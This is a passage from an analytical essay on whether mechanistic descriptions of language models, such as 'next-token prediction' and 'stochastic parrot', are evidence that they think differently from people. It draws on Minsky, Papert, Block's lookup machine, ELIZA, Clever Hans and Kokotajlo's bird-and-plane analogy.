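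"Revisionism" is a convenient label for this objection. It has no known first user, and the writers discussed here made their arguments without it. Millière and Buckner use the word "revisionist", but they apply it to neural networks that might produce structured thought without the discrete symbols that older theories require. The label is slightly misleading because it suggests that people had a theory of how humans do the task and then changed it. Usually they had no theory, and where they did, the charge may not apply. For example, Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that a set of formal rules could capture the grammar of a language. A linguist who found this convincing at the time was not inventing a difference between people and GPT-2 to discredit the model. The linguist may be wrong about grammar, but for reasons unrelated to language models.

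The remaining option is to conclude that people are simpler than we thought. Scott Alexander's unsent reply about the researcher's mother made this point as a joke, and Minsky made it seriously. He denied any substantial difference between ordinary and creative thought. He thought a work seems more creative the less the critic understands how the artist made it, and that a genius may just be someone who, perhaps through some accident of childhood, got interested in how to learn better and then improved faster and faster. Minsky may be right, but "people are simple too" is a claim about people, just as premise 2 is, and it needs the same kind of evidence. An enthusiast who asserts it on seeing a clever program makes the sceptic's mistake in the other direction.

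### Why premise 2 seems obvious

Most people find premise 2 obvious before they have heard any evidence for it. Papert discussed several reasons for this in his memo against Hubert Dreyfus, an MIT philosopher who held that some kinds of intelligent activity were beyond any digital computer. The memo is an ill-tempered draft, and Dreyfus might reasonably have complained about how Papert treated him, but its explanations are useful whether or not they apply to Dreyfus.

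One reason comes from introspection, since playing chess does not feel like running a program. Papert replied that the sky doesn't look like a mosaic either, even though separate cells in the retina register it. He added that asking how a determinate process could produce an experience of indeterminacy is like asking how small neural activity could produce an experience of largeness. Minsky made the related point that people can report little about how they think, and that someone trying to explain where an idea came from usually ends up saying something like "It occurred to me".

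People also compare machines with an idealised person. Dreyfus discussed a man betting on a horse race, where there is always another fact that might matter. The horse may have an allergy, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. Dreyfus argued that a machine that left out some of these facts to finish its calculation would sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert answered that any actual person would sometimes do worse than some other intelligent human too, because nobody at the racetrack considers an infinite number of facts. He called it the "superhuman human fallacy" to exaggerate people's abilities in this way, which makes premise 2 look true.

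Papert's "unthinkable fallacy" is to declare that no procedure could do a task because one can't think of such a procedure. Dreyfus worried that the meaning of each word in a sentence depends on the context, while the context depends on the meaning of each word, so that a computer would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert offered a pair of equations:

*x* + *y* = 101
*x* − *y* = 99

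By the same reasoning, nobody could solve these equations, because *x* depends on *y* and *y* depends on *x*. But *x* is 100 and *y* is 1. The example shows that this kind of circular dependence need not be an obstacle, and that being unable to imagine a mechanism mostly reflects the limits of one's imagination. It doesn't show that language is as easy as algebra.

The most circular reason starts from the failures of machines. Dreyfus credited people with three "uniquely human forms of information processing", including a tolerance for ambiguity. Papert could not tell whether Dreyfus was arguing that people have these powers and so computers can't match them, or that computers can't match people and so people must have these powers. The second argument makes the theory of human beings depend on the current state of programming. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur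 chess. While his next paper was in press, he played a new program by Richard Greenblatt, in a game Papert arranged, and lost. Papert asked whether the earlier programs had played badly because they were computers or because they were ignorant computers, a question that studying the people who beat them could not have answered.

Actual programs also gave reasons to distrust the feeling that a task is too subtle for a simple method. Everything people say about the intuitive, holistic character of chess applies just as well to checkers, yet Arthur Samuel had written a checkers program that got good results with what Papert called a very simple algorithm. Papert acknowledged that the program made no attempt to think like a person and that its success might have been due to special features of checkers.

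Minsky found that a task that feels harder to people can even need a simpler program. In 1961 James Slagle wrote a program that solved calculus problems well enough to get an A on an MIT exam, and it needed only about a hundred facts. About ten years later, Terry Winograd's program for stacking children's blocks needed around a thousand, and more kinds of interaction between its parts. So the difficulty of calculus is weak evidence that students use an elaborate mechanism to do it.

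None of this shows that premise 2 is false. A student might well use a thousand facts where Slagle's program used a hundred. For some programs, premise 2 is easy to support. In the 1960s Daniel Bobrow wrote a program that solved algebra problems stated in English, including one about the ages of Bill, his father and his father's uncle. The program relied on the rule of thumb that "is" usually means "equals" and had no information connecting ages with time. Anyone can check that students do know about this connection by asking them, which gives modest evidence about students.

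### The redescription fallacy

A critic might skip premise 2 and argue directly from the simplicity of a machine's parts to the conclusion that it lacks an ability. Minsky thought that computer specialists were especially prone to this, because they were used to explaining that a computer contains nothing but little electric currents. They could understand each circuit by logic, so they concluded that the circuits could do only logic. He compared this to thinking you could work out what houses are for from knowing how bricks work.

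Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy. It consists of arguing that a system can't have, or can't be a good model of, some cognitive capacity simply because its operations can be described in less abstract and more deflating terms. For a language model, those terms might be "statistical calculations", "linear algebra" or "next-token prediction". By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers that strike strings, and a brain could not produce thought because its activity is a collection of neural firings.

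The example of the brain shows why the critic needs premise 2. Without it, the argument also proves that people can't think. To avoid that conclusion, the critic has to say that a simple description leaves out part of people's thinking but nothing of what the machine does. This may be so, but the argument then depends on the evidence for that difference.

Millière and Buckner accept an inference from a low-level description of a system to a limit on its abilities when there is evidence that a system of that kind is inherently incapable of the task. A pianist, for example, cannot make a single note grow louder after striking it. The hammers explain why, and we can know this without hearing a particular piano. The question for a language model is whether "it predicts the next token" explains a limit in the same way. Millière and Buckner think that a model's general characteristics, such as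 its architecture, training objective, size and training data, are often not enough to settle what it can do, so researchers also have to test how the trained model behaves and examine what happens inside it.

A sceptic could answer that the burden of proof is on the other side. Psychologists who study animals have long followed Morgan's Canon, a rule against crediting an animal with a sophisticated mental process if a simpler one would explain what it does. Millière and Buckner propose something similar for language models. They start from the hypothesis that the model merely retrieves stored answers, like Block's lookup machine, and then see whether the evidence refutes it. That is a sensible way to do research, but a starting hypothesis is not a finding, and this one is only about models. A sceptic who applied the rule evenly would also start with the simplest explanation of human performance,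 and would have no difference between people and models to report until some evidence came in.

Grzankowski and colleagues raise a different difficulty. The critic has to decide which level of description to stop at. If a language model is really just a next-token predictor, why isn't it really just a number cruncher, given that there is only arithmetic at a lower level? They answer that developers optimised the numbers for predicting tokens, so prediction is what the number crunching is for. But developers then optimise most models for answering questions and giving advice. Someone who accepts the reason for moving up from numbers to tokens should therefore also move up from predicting tokens to answering questions and giving advice.

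They illustrate this with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, and became a toy when children started playing with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. WD-40 is a water-displacing spray that many people use as a lubricant, but as far as they can tell the company has never much changed the basic product to improve it as a lubricant, so they say it is still a water displacer. Language models are more like Play-Doh. This is a good reason to drop the word "just", but it explains little about how the machine works, because an object can acquire a new function without working in a new way. The argument also doesn't apply to a base model, which has had none of the later training.

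Their other argument, about explanation, does apply to base models. Imagine one system trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so prediction alone can't explain why the baseball system knows who pitched well in the 1970s but can't say how to whisk an egg. A reductionist could reply that the two systems were trained on different text. That is surely part of the explanation, but it relies on what each system learned from its text as well as the fact that it predicts the next token.

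Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a dispute in biology. Some biologists once hoped to explain evolution entirely by competition between genes. Others replied that organisms copy their genes but live, die and reproduce as wholes, so a theory that mentioned only genes would miss much of what happens. Similarly, a model assembles its answer token by token, but describing only that process leaves out the structure that makes the tokens an answer. The critic can accept this and still maintain that people have a different structure.

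### A simple objective and a complicated result

A language model's training objective fits in one line, but nobody chose what the model learned from it. The objective is the easiest thing to state about the model, so people tend to treat it as a full description, and so the model looks simple.

Two older thought experiments show that a simple mechanism can produce complicated behaviour. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon described an ant crossing a beach. Its winding path would be hard to describe geometrically, but the ant may be following very simple rules, such as heading for home and going around obstacles. Most of the complexity in the path comes from the pebbles and dunes. Simon suggested that people's behaviour might also look complicated largely because they live in complicated surroundings.

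Valentino Braitenberg's *Vehicles* (1984) describes imaginary toy carts with a light sensor and a motor on each side. In one cart, each sensor drives the motor on its own side. A lamp on the left makes the left wheel turn faster, so the cart swerves right and appears afraid of the lamp. If the builder crosses the wires, the cart turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it gets closer, as though attacking. An observer who didn't know about the wires would probably guess that the mechanism was much more complicated.

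These examples undermine one common reason for believing premise 2, that human behaviour is too rich to come from anything simple, but they don't show that it does come from something simple. They equally undermine the enthusiast's conclusion that a machine must work like a person because it behaves like one, which is the mistake Braitenberg's observer makes.

A trained language model also differs from the ant because it carries much of the complexity inside it. The ant's rules stay simple, and the complexity of its path comes from the beach each time it crosses. A network starts with a simple training rule, but training leaves traces of an enormous amount of text in its parameters. Describing it as a next-token predictor leaves out what it has learned from that text. Simon might have accepted this omission, since he preferred to count most of what people remember as part of their surroundings.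 But anyone who counts the model's memory as part of its surroundings has to do the same for a person's memory.

*Against LLM Reductionism* illustrates the gap between the objective and the result with a deliberately horrible story. A hundred thousand chimpanzees grow up in isolation, and then each has to guess the next word in pieces of text from the internet. Only the best one per cent breed, and this goes on for a trillion years. At first, chimpanzees that often guess "the" do best. Later ones complete "from time to" with "time". Eventually some can use "Jeff Bezos is Amazon's CEO" to complete "Amazon's CEO is" correctly. By then their guessing habits are hard to distinguish from knowledge and inference. The objective never changes, and we can infer almost nothing from it about the animals at the end. Grunewald, who wrote the essay, calls the story speculative and admits that evolution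 differs from the way developers train networks. The story therefore can't show what training has actually produced, but it does show that "it was only ever selected for predicting words" doesn't rule much out.

Evolution gave people a simple objective too, and Scott Alexander gives the fullest version of this reply in Astral Codex Ten. He describes a person as the product of several processes, one inside another. The genome is too small to hold everything useful, and it can't contain the words of a child's native language, so evolution produced brains that learn. If the theory of predictive coding is right, they learn by predicting what they will sense. For a language model, the AI company takes the place of evolution, and next-token prediction takes the place of sensory prediction.

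Alexander argues that critics compare different levels, describing the machine by how it learned and the person by what the person knows. He suggests, while calling this an oversimplification, that a child learns addition partly because only addition reliably predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". But nobody says that the child is merely predicting the teacher. The purpose of the process that shaped a system also need not guide what the system does. For example, a monk who takes a vow of celibacy makes the decision with a brain that evolved to promote reproduction.

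Alexander admits that the popular comparison between evolution and next-token prediction is slightly off. In his scheme, evolution corresponds to the company, and the brain's prediction of its senses corresponds to next-token prediction. The comparison with the brain matches the levels properly but relies on predictive coding, which is a theory rather than settled science. The comparison with evolution relies on settled science, and although its levels are mismatched, it still provides the one counterexample needed to refute the claim that a simple objective can produce only simple thinking.

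The argument is not enough to show that machines and people think alike, since selection for survival and reproduction also produced oysters, which can't do arithmetic. Alexander believes that the inside of a model probably looks like a model of the world, as the inside of a person does, and that the low-level workings of the two are about equally strange. He supports this with some findings from inside a model and a brain, but grants that their algorithms will differ and that some of the differences might be important. The essay's argument against the critics succeeds, but its conjecture about the likeness between machines and people would need much more evidence.

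### How much a simple description should change anyone's mind

It helps to put numbers on this, as long as nobody takes them for measurements. Suppose someone begins with no opinion about whether a machine works like people at some task, and gives each possibility a probability of 50%. Call the possibility that it works differently *D* and the possibility that it works like people *S*. Then they learn a fact *E*. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability that the machine works differently:

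P(*D* | *E*) = P(*E* | *D*) P(*D*) / [P(*E* | *D*) P(*D*) + P(*E* | *S*) P(*S*)]

Let *E* be the fact that someone can describe the machine in simple terms. Such descriptions are easy to find, as the piano and the brain both show. Suppose one exists for 95% of the systems that work differently from people and for 90% of those that work like people. If the machine is equally likely to be either kind, then learning *E* raises the probability that it works differently only from 50% to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45), or about 51%, even though the description is true.

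Now let *E* be a finding that bears on both the machine and people, for example that the two make their mistakes on different problems. Suppose researchers would find this for 60% of the systems that work differently from people and for only 15% of those that work like them. The probability that the machine works differently rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.075), which is 80%. The rise depends on the ratio between the two percentages, which is four to one here and was barely more than one to one for the simple description.

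A critic could hardly make up the difference by adding more descriptions of the machine, such as that it predicts tokens, multiplies matrices, or does statistics on the internet. With the same invented figures, it would take about 26 independent descriptions to match the one finding about mistakes. These descriptions aren't independent, because they mostly restate the same few facts about the machine.

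Not everyone has to start at 50%. Someone might start with an 80% probability of a difference, perhaps because a brain and a data centre have such different histories and learn from such different amounts of data. The simple description raises this person's estimate only to about 81%, but the revisionism charge gives them no reason to lower it. Grunewald is an example. *Against LLM Reductionism* says early on that what happens inside a language model seems to be little like what happens in a human mind, then spends most of its length arguing that "just autocomplete" is a bad description. These positions are consistent, because he believes step 3 but rejects a popular argument for it.

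So the charge of revisionism defeats an argument that machines differ from people, but it doesn't show that they are alike. Minsky concluded that there is something wrong with any claim to know the differences between people and possible machines, because nobody knows enough about either. For the same reason, we should also doubt any claim to know that there are no important differences.

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the small angled strokes at their ends. Dreyfus had assumed that a machine scanning the lines point by point would find them equal. Papert reported that some existing programs were in fact subject to an illusion in the same direction as the human one. But he did not claim that the programs saw as people do. He wrote that nobody could say the cause was the same, because there was no satisfactory theory of why people see the illusion.

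## When a simple mechanism is good evidence of a difference

Learning how a machine works should sometimes change our opinion of it. The clearest example is Block's lookup machine, which nobody could build. Block invented it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to refute definitions of intelligence that mention only behaviour. He took what he thought was the best such definition, on which a system is intelligent in conversation if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. He described a machine that has this capacity but, he argued, is not intelligent at all.

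### Looking up every reply

In an hour, people can type only a finite number of strings of sentences. In Block's story, a large team picks out every string that reads as a conversation in which at least one side talks sense, and records these on tape. To keep the personality consistent, the team might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. An interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that string, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds a string that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

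Block says this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of that pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We stop thinking the man is brilliant once we learn where his brilliant moves come from.

Block rules out only one way of producing behaviour, which is looking up recorded replies. He doesn't require a machine to think as people do, and says it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent because their minds worked on different principles. He also considers whether people look up their replies. He answers that his readers will easily think of objections to his paper, and that nobody could seriously believe someone had recorded those objections in advance. He adds that experiments in cognitive psychology, though crude, are overwhelmingly evidence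 against the idea. Block therefore defends a premise that critics of language models usually leave unstated, that people don't work this way themselves.

His argument works against a purely behavioural definition of intelligence, but it doesn't show that a good conversation is weak evidence of intelligence, just as the possibility of a perfect forgery doesn't show that most banknotes are fake. It also gives no reason to doubt the machine's ability, since the machine sustains a conversation for an hour.

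Defenders of behavioural definitions have tried to exclude the machine. One proposal, which Block credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, adds that the system must avoid methods that need exponentially more resources as the task gets longer. Block replies that this is a condition on what happens inside the system, which is what he was arguing for, and he seems to be right. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that the table must be exhaustive, without any vaguely imagined tricks, and that it can't come from sentient beings who act out a response to every possible input. Block's team would apparently break the second rule. But he had already argued in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tape had arisen by cosmic accident, because its processing would be just as elementary.

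### The size of the table

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculates how much such a machine would have to store. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are (10⁴)¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible conversations of 100 words. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even with a whole conversation stored on every atom, the table would fill 10³²⁰ universes.

Most of these strings are gibberish that no interrogator would type, so the figure overstates the problem for Block. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) uses an estimate of about five bits of information per English word, equivalent to 32 equally likely choices. That still leaves 32¹⁰⁰ strings, or about 10¹⁵⁰.

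Shieber also calculated how long a conversation the machine could sustain if it stored one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. Matter can hold far less than that. He assumed that people talk at 200 words a minute and that signals cross the store no faster than light, and got about 27 seconds. A machine a mile in radius, storing a terabit in each cubic centimetre, could sustain less than six seconds. Extra storage adds little time because each additional word multiplies the size of the table by 32.

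Shieber concludes that the memorizing machine is no objection to Turing's test. Block had anticipated the complaint that such a machine could not be built, and put the number of strings in an hour's test at 10¹⁵⁰⁰. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, since he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Both can be right, because Block's machine refutes a definition of intelligence, while Shieber's calculation shows that nobody having a long conversation with a real machine needs to worry that it is looking up whole conversations.

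Language models are real machines, so this applies to them. A model with around 10¹² parameters, at 16 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Choi puts a 100-word reply at roughly 1,300 bits, so the model could store about twelve billion replies, but there are some 10¹⁵⁰ possible conversations. When it responds sensibly to a new conversation, it must be using something more compact than a list of answers. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't supply 13 × 12, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out, but a short set of rules for carrying digits can.

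*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a network that researchers watched learn modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network first memorized the training examples, then found a general method, and then discarded the memorized answers.

But a model can compress its training text into bad rules as well as good ones. Choi says that a system knows a domain if its description stays the same size while its correct outputs increase without limit, and he lists language models among the systems that know. The size argument doesn't establish that they belong on that list, because it shows only that a model uses rules of some sort. Testing is needed to find out whether those rules give correct answers. Block himself suggested that a machine might converse as well as most people do by combining a fairly small table with a bag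 of tricks. Millière and Buckner ask whether language models are approximate lookup tables of roughly this kind, and the evidence they survey mostly suggests that they are not, with some qualifications.

### ELIZA

The bag of tricks Block had in mind came from ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. According to Block, it took about two hundred lines of code. It looked for keywords and ranked them, with "father" above "everybody". If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, ELIZA might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. It swapped "you" and "I" to turn statements into questions. It also saved sentences containing "my" and brought them up again when it found no keyword. If nothing else worked, it gave a stock reply, such as asking who the psychiatrist was.

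ELIZA was good at fooling people for a short time. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The "ELIZA effect" is the tendency to credit a program with more understanding than it has. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam later objected that he treated the story as evidence of stupidity, when she thought it showed how much the secretary needed somewhere to put her feelings. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that many users avoided questions they knew would confuse the program, so some of its apparent intelligence came from the users.

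Anyone who knows ELIZA's rules can predict where it will fail. A remark about the father of modern chemistry should prompt it to ask about the user's own father. If a user mentions a boyfriend early on, ELIZA may bring him up again after the user remarks on the weather, because it returns to saved sentences without checking whether they are relevant. Block says that ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do.

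We learn more from knowing ELIZA's mechanism than from knowing the lookup machine's. A short session with ELIZA suggests that it could discuss someone's family problems, but its rules show that it can't. Block's machine can hold the conversation, and we learn only that it does so unintelligently.

### Clever Hans and his successors

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. His owner seems to have believed he had taught Hans to calculate, and Hans could often answer strangers when the owner was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied the conditions and found that Hans did very well when he could see the questioner and the questioner knew the answer, and badly otherwise. Questioners unknowingly leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, then made a tiny head movement when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst could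 start and stop the tapping by making the same movements on purpose.

Pfungst knew almost nothing about the horse's brain, but he had found that Hans got his answers by watching the questioner, and from this he could predict that Hans would fail behind a screen. He also didn't have to assume anything about people, because a child who can add can do it even when the teacher doesn't know the answer.

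Image classifiers have done something similar, called shortcut learning, in which a network picks up a cue that works on its training data instead of the one its developers intended. Some networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays learned to recognise which hospital had taken the picture, partly from the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. This helped because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, but accuracy tended to drop on X-rays from a new hospital. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported tests with pictures that combined the shape of a cat with the texture of elephant skin. Standard networks of the time usually classified the pictures by texture, while people nearly always classified them by shape.

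The same researchers retrained a network on images whose textures they had made useless as a clue, and it came to rely on shape. Some much larger networks, trained on bigger and more varied collections, have since come considerably closer to people on such pictures. The preference for texture therefore reflected what particular networks had learned, rather than a permanent limit on neural networks.

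### The stochastic parrot

Many people who call language models "stochastic parrots" mean that the models rely on a similar trick. The phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which describes a language model as a system "for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities about how the forms combine, "without any reference to meaning". The paper's explanation of why the output seems meaningful resembles the ELIZA effect. Readers automatically picture a speaker with beliefs and intentions, even when there is none.

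Bender, Gebru and colleagues have some evidence like Pfungst's. When researchers removed accidental cues to the right answer from tests of language understanding, they found that models had been relying on those cues. That is a good reason to doubt that those models' scores measured understanding. But Bender, Gebru and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion, that nothing a language model writes can rest on an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a sense of what the reader is thinking, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

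By this reasoning, a trained model must lack whatever its training data lacked. The network that learned to track an Othello board from lists of moves is a counterexample, at least for models of the world. The claim about intent is harder to refute, because predicting moves or words doesn't require wanting to tell anyone anything, but it is also less relevant to what a machine can do.

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, test a strong version of the claim: that the patterns a model uses never go much deeper than which words tend to occur together. Their prompts described invented languages with rules rarely or never found in real ones, and gave no examples of correct output. Familiar word patterns would often lead a model to the wrong answer, so it would have to use the content of the instructions. They ran each prompt type 50 times on each of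 five systems, including GPT-4o and a base model from the Llama family. In all three groups of tasks, the models' answers moved in the direction the rules required. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and a few translations matched the answer key exactly.

These are initial results from a preprint, and some of the models did much worse than others. Zimmerman and colleagues claim to have shown that some abstraction from meaning exists, but explicitly do not claim that the models understand as people do. Someone can accept every result and still call the models "parrots" if the word means only that they have no communicative intent, but not if it means that they can only recombine familiar sequences.

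Recent writers disagree about whether the parrot metaphor still fits "reasoning" models. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that the metaphor has reached its limits because these models, unlike parrots, gain information from their own utterances, though not in the way human reasoners do. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) defends a later version of the original view, arguing that language models have a "stochastic core" and only appear to perform abduction, which is inference to the explanation that best fits the facts. But almost any process could end with a random choice among likely words, so the randomness doesn't show what came before it.

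### People who do the work first

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that human designers do most of the problem-solving before a model starts. He lists seventeen human contributions, including the training data, the number of layers, the training task, the choice of problems and the prompt, and only one machine contribution, the adjustment of parameters. He compares crediting the model with intelligence to crediting someone with running a marathon when they drove to within a few feet of the finish and walked the rest. He calls this reliance on people "anthropogenic debt", and he thinks a machine would have to overcome this reliance before it could cover the full range of human problem-solving, which is how he defines AGI.

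One of Roitblat's examples is a study that compared doctors with the "standalone" performance of a language model at diagnosis. The researchers had spent significant time developing the model's prompt, so he gives the prompt writer much of the credit. This is a fair criticism of that comparison, but not every success depends on such a prompt. Kelsey Piper, for example, told Claude little more than that a screenshot of the error was on her desktop.

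The list itself is less persuasive, because the number of entries on each side is a poor measure of how much each side contributed. "Parameter adjustments" describes how the model learned but not what it can do as a result. People didn't design their own brains or choose their first language either. Block addressed a version of this objection in 1981. He wrote that if engineers build a machine that can learn and solve problems, its intelligence is its own, just as a person's intelligence is their own even though their parents did a great deal to produce it. His lookup machine is different because someone wrote each of its replies in advance, whereas nobody wrote most of the replies that a language model gives.

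Roitblat also predicts that current models can report solutions to what he calls insight problems when people have published them, but can't solve insight problems that have no known answer. This prediction is more useful than the list. In one insight problem, two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the task is to work out whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying arrangements takes a very long time. It is much quicker to notice that every domino covers one square of each colour, while the missing corners were the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and only 30 of the other, so the dominoes can't cover them all.

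A test of this would need insight problems with unpublished solutions and prompts without hints. A model that solved such problems would refute the prediction, but Roitblat would still be right that people usually choose the problem. If general capability includes finding and framing problems, a machine that solves only the problems people give it doesn't yet have general capability.

### Three conditions

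ELIZA and Clever Hans suggest when a description of a mechanism is good evidence that a system lacks an ability:

1. It describes the procedure that the system actually uses for the task.
2. People know that procedure in enough detail to work out what it will do in new cases.
3. It predicts specific failures, and someone then observes them.

If people don't fail in the same places, the description is also evidence of a difference from people. Block stipulates that his machine meets the first two conditions. It doesn't meet the third, because it never fails during the hour, so the example bears on whether the machine is intelligent but not on what it can do.

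The statement that a language model only predicts the next token fails the first condition. It describes a training task and the form of the output, but not how the model arrives at one token instead of another. Block's machine, ELIZA and a program that multiplied correctly could all produce their output one token at a time. Because the statement fits all of them, we can't use it to predict which questions a model will get wrong, and it fails the other two conditions as well. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) makes the related point that the initial training objective doesn't set the limits of the finished system.

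A critic can make a stronger case by predicting a specific failure. For example, one might expect a model trained on likely text to slip towards familiar phrasing when the instructions call for something strange. Consistent with this, Zimmerman and colleagues found that superficial plausibility still strongly constrained what their models wrote. This is evidence of a bias, but the same models sometimes overcame it.

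A better example is the way some tokenizers split long numbers. Millière and Buckner blame this for much of the trouble language models could have with arithmetic. Engineers can see exactly where the splits fall. A critic who cites them can point to a real mechanism and to failures that fit it, but only in arithmetic and only for models that split numbers that way.

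## Whether working differently means being less able

Hardly anyone disputes that machines differ from people in their hardware. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all", and computational neuroscientists in the same article were untroubled by the difference. It is harder to say what a difference in mechanism implies about the tasks a machine can do.

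### One function, many mechanisms

Philosophers call a function multiply realisable if different mechanisms can perform it. Marr's cash register, for example, could add in decimal or binary, using brass wheels or transistors. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam applied the idea to minds, arguing that creatures with very different nervous systems could all feel pain.

If more than one mechanism can produce an ability, a machine can have the ability without the human mechanism. For example, some researchers had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback like the brain's. Funke, Borowski and colleagues concluded in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021) that feedback might not be necessary. People may well use feedback for those tasks, even if a machine can do them without it.

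Multiple realisability means only that another mechanism could do the job, and a particular machine may not have one that does.

### Human-like and human-level

A machine is human-like at a task if it does it the way people do, and human-level if it does it as well as some stated group of people. A pocket calculator is far above human level at arithmetic without being human-like. A program that reproduced the subtraction mistakes of eight-year-olds would be human-like in that respect but well below the level of a competent adult.

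In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning*, Kempt and Lavie propose asking whether the reasoning of the newer models is human-level rather than whether it is human-like. They argue that machine speech can be fundamentally different from human speech without being fundamentally worse. They count what these models do as reasoning because it can solve problems and produce new information, even if the model understands nothing. People also sometimes use a learned shortcut without understanding why it works.

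They cite a finding that illustrates the difference from people. On some tasks, a model can get the same result when meaningless filler tokens replace its written reasoning, but it fails when it has neither. A student would not expect writing dots to help in place of working through a problem.

But Kempt and Lavie also call this reasoning brittle, because unusual inputs easily cause errors and one wrong step can ruin all the steps that follow. They reply that most people, most of the time, do not reason like Aristotle or Newton either. That is a fair answer if the standard is the average person, but it doesn't settle whether the machine is human-level across the same range of problems. A model could match the average person's score while failing on questions that almost nobody gets wrong.

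### Birds, brains and planes

The aeroplane is the usual example of a different mechanism doing the same job, because it flies without flapping. Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) develops the comparison through two imaginary debaters, Shorty and Longs, who argue about AI and then have the same argument about flying machines in the late 1800s.

Shorty thinks that brains are giant neural networks, so engineers can build human-level AI by making giant neural networks. Once a network is as big as a brain and has trained for the equivalent of a human lifetime, Shorty expects the remaining details to take a few years. Longs replies that networks differ from brains in many ways. Networks learn by backpropagation, a procedure that works out how to adjust each parameter, and brains probably learn some other way. Networks also leave out much of the brain's chemistry and its ability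 to reassign functions after damage. In the version about flight, Shorty says that engineers need motors with the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, and Longs objects that birds flap, respond to tiny eddies in the air and grow new feathers.

Shorty was right about flight. Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the key variable before he had any data. A research assistant then collected figures for old engines, and these showed that engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle at about the time people first flew.

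Kokotajlo uses this to challenge a common argument that powerful AI must be far off because the brain has some important property X, nobody knows how to build X, and evolution took a long time to produce it. He replies that evolution produces complicated, efficient designs whether or not simpler ones would work. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and would hardly fit through the birth canal, so evolution favored efficient designs even if a bigger, cruder brain could have done the same things. Engineers are freer to use crude designs. We would expect to find a complicated brain whether or not AI is difficult, so by Bayes' theorem, finding one is almost no evidence that it is.

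To repair the argument, Kokotajlo says, a critic has to show that AI needs X and that engineers won't work out X soon after they have enough size and training time. His example of X is learning from little data. A critic could argue that jobs such as running a company or leading an army provide too few examples for a slow learner, and that decades of research have failed to make machines learn as quickly as people. Kokotajlo thinks this is a good argument but isn't persuaded. Someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines needed the energy efficiency of birds, or that nobody would soon learn to steer them. Flying machines turned out not to need that efficiency, and steering them was less difficult than it looked.

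The analogy is weaker as support for general capability. Flight has a simple measure of success, which is whether a machine stays up under its own power, but general ability has no such measure. Aeroplanes still can't do everything birds can, such as perch on a twig, heal a torn wing or live on insects. The sufficiency claim concerns the full range of human abilities, so it is more like matching everything a bird can do than like matching flight alone. Kokotajlo's comparison suits his own forecast much better, because he was predicting "transformative" AI, which could be a powerful set of research tools and need not match people at everything.

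The choice of technology to compare AI with also matters. Stars show that nuclear fusion is possible, and physicists have understood its basic temperature and pressure requirements for decades, but no commercial power station runs on fusion. Flight may have been unusually easy, since it evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence seems to have evolved only once. Kokotajlo calls the precedent weak evidence and would like a study of other cases.

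The aeroplane is also more like a bird than people tend to suppose. *brains planes blimps and algorithms* points out that the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds and then built a machine with wings. An airship, which floats, is a better example of something that flies on a different principle. Kokotajlo answers that insight determined who invented the aeroplane but not in which decade. He may be right, but extra power can't replace every insight. He tried to show that it could by describing a craft with very strong motors and a low centre of gravity to keep it stable, but later conceded that a low centre of gravity wouldn't help.

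### Failing a test for the wrong reason

A machine can have a clearly defined ability and still fail a test of it. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) applies a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. English speakers who accidentally say "I swimmed yesterday" still know the past tense of "swim".

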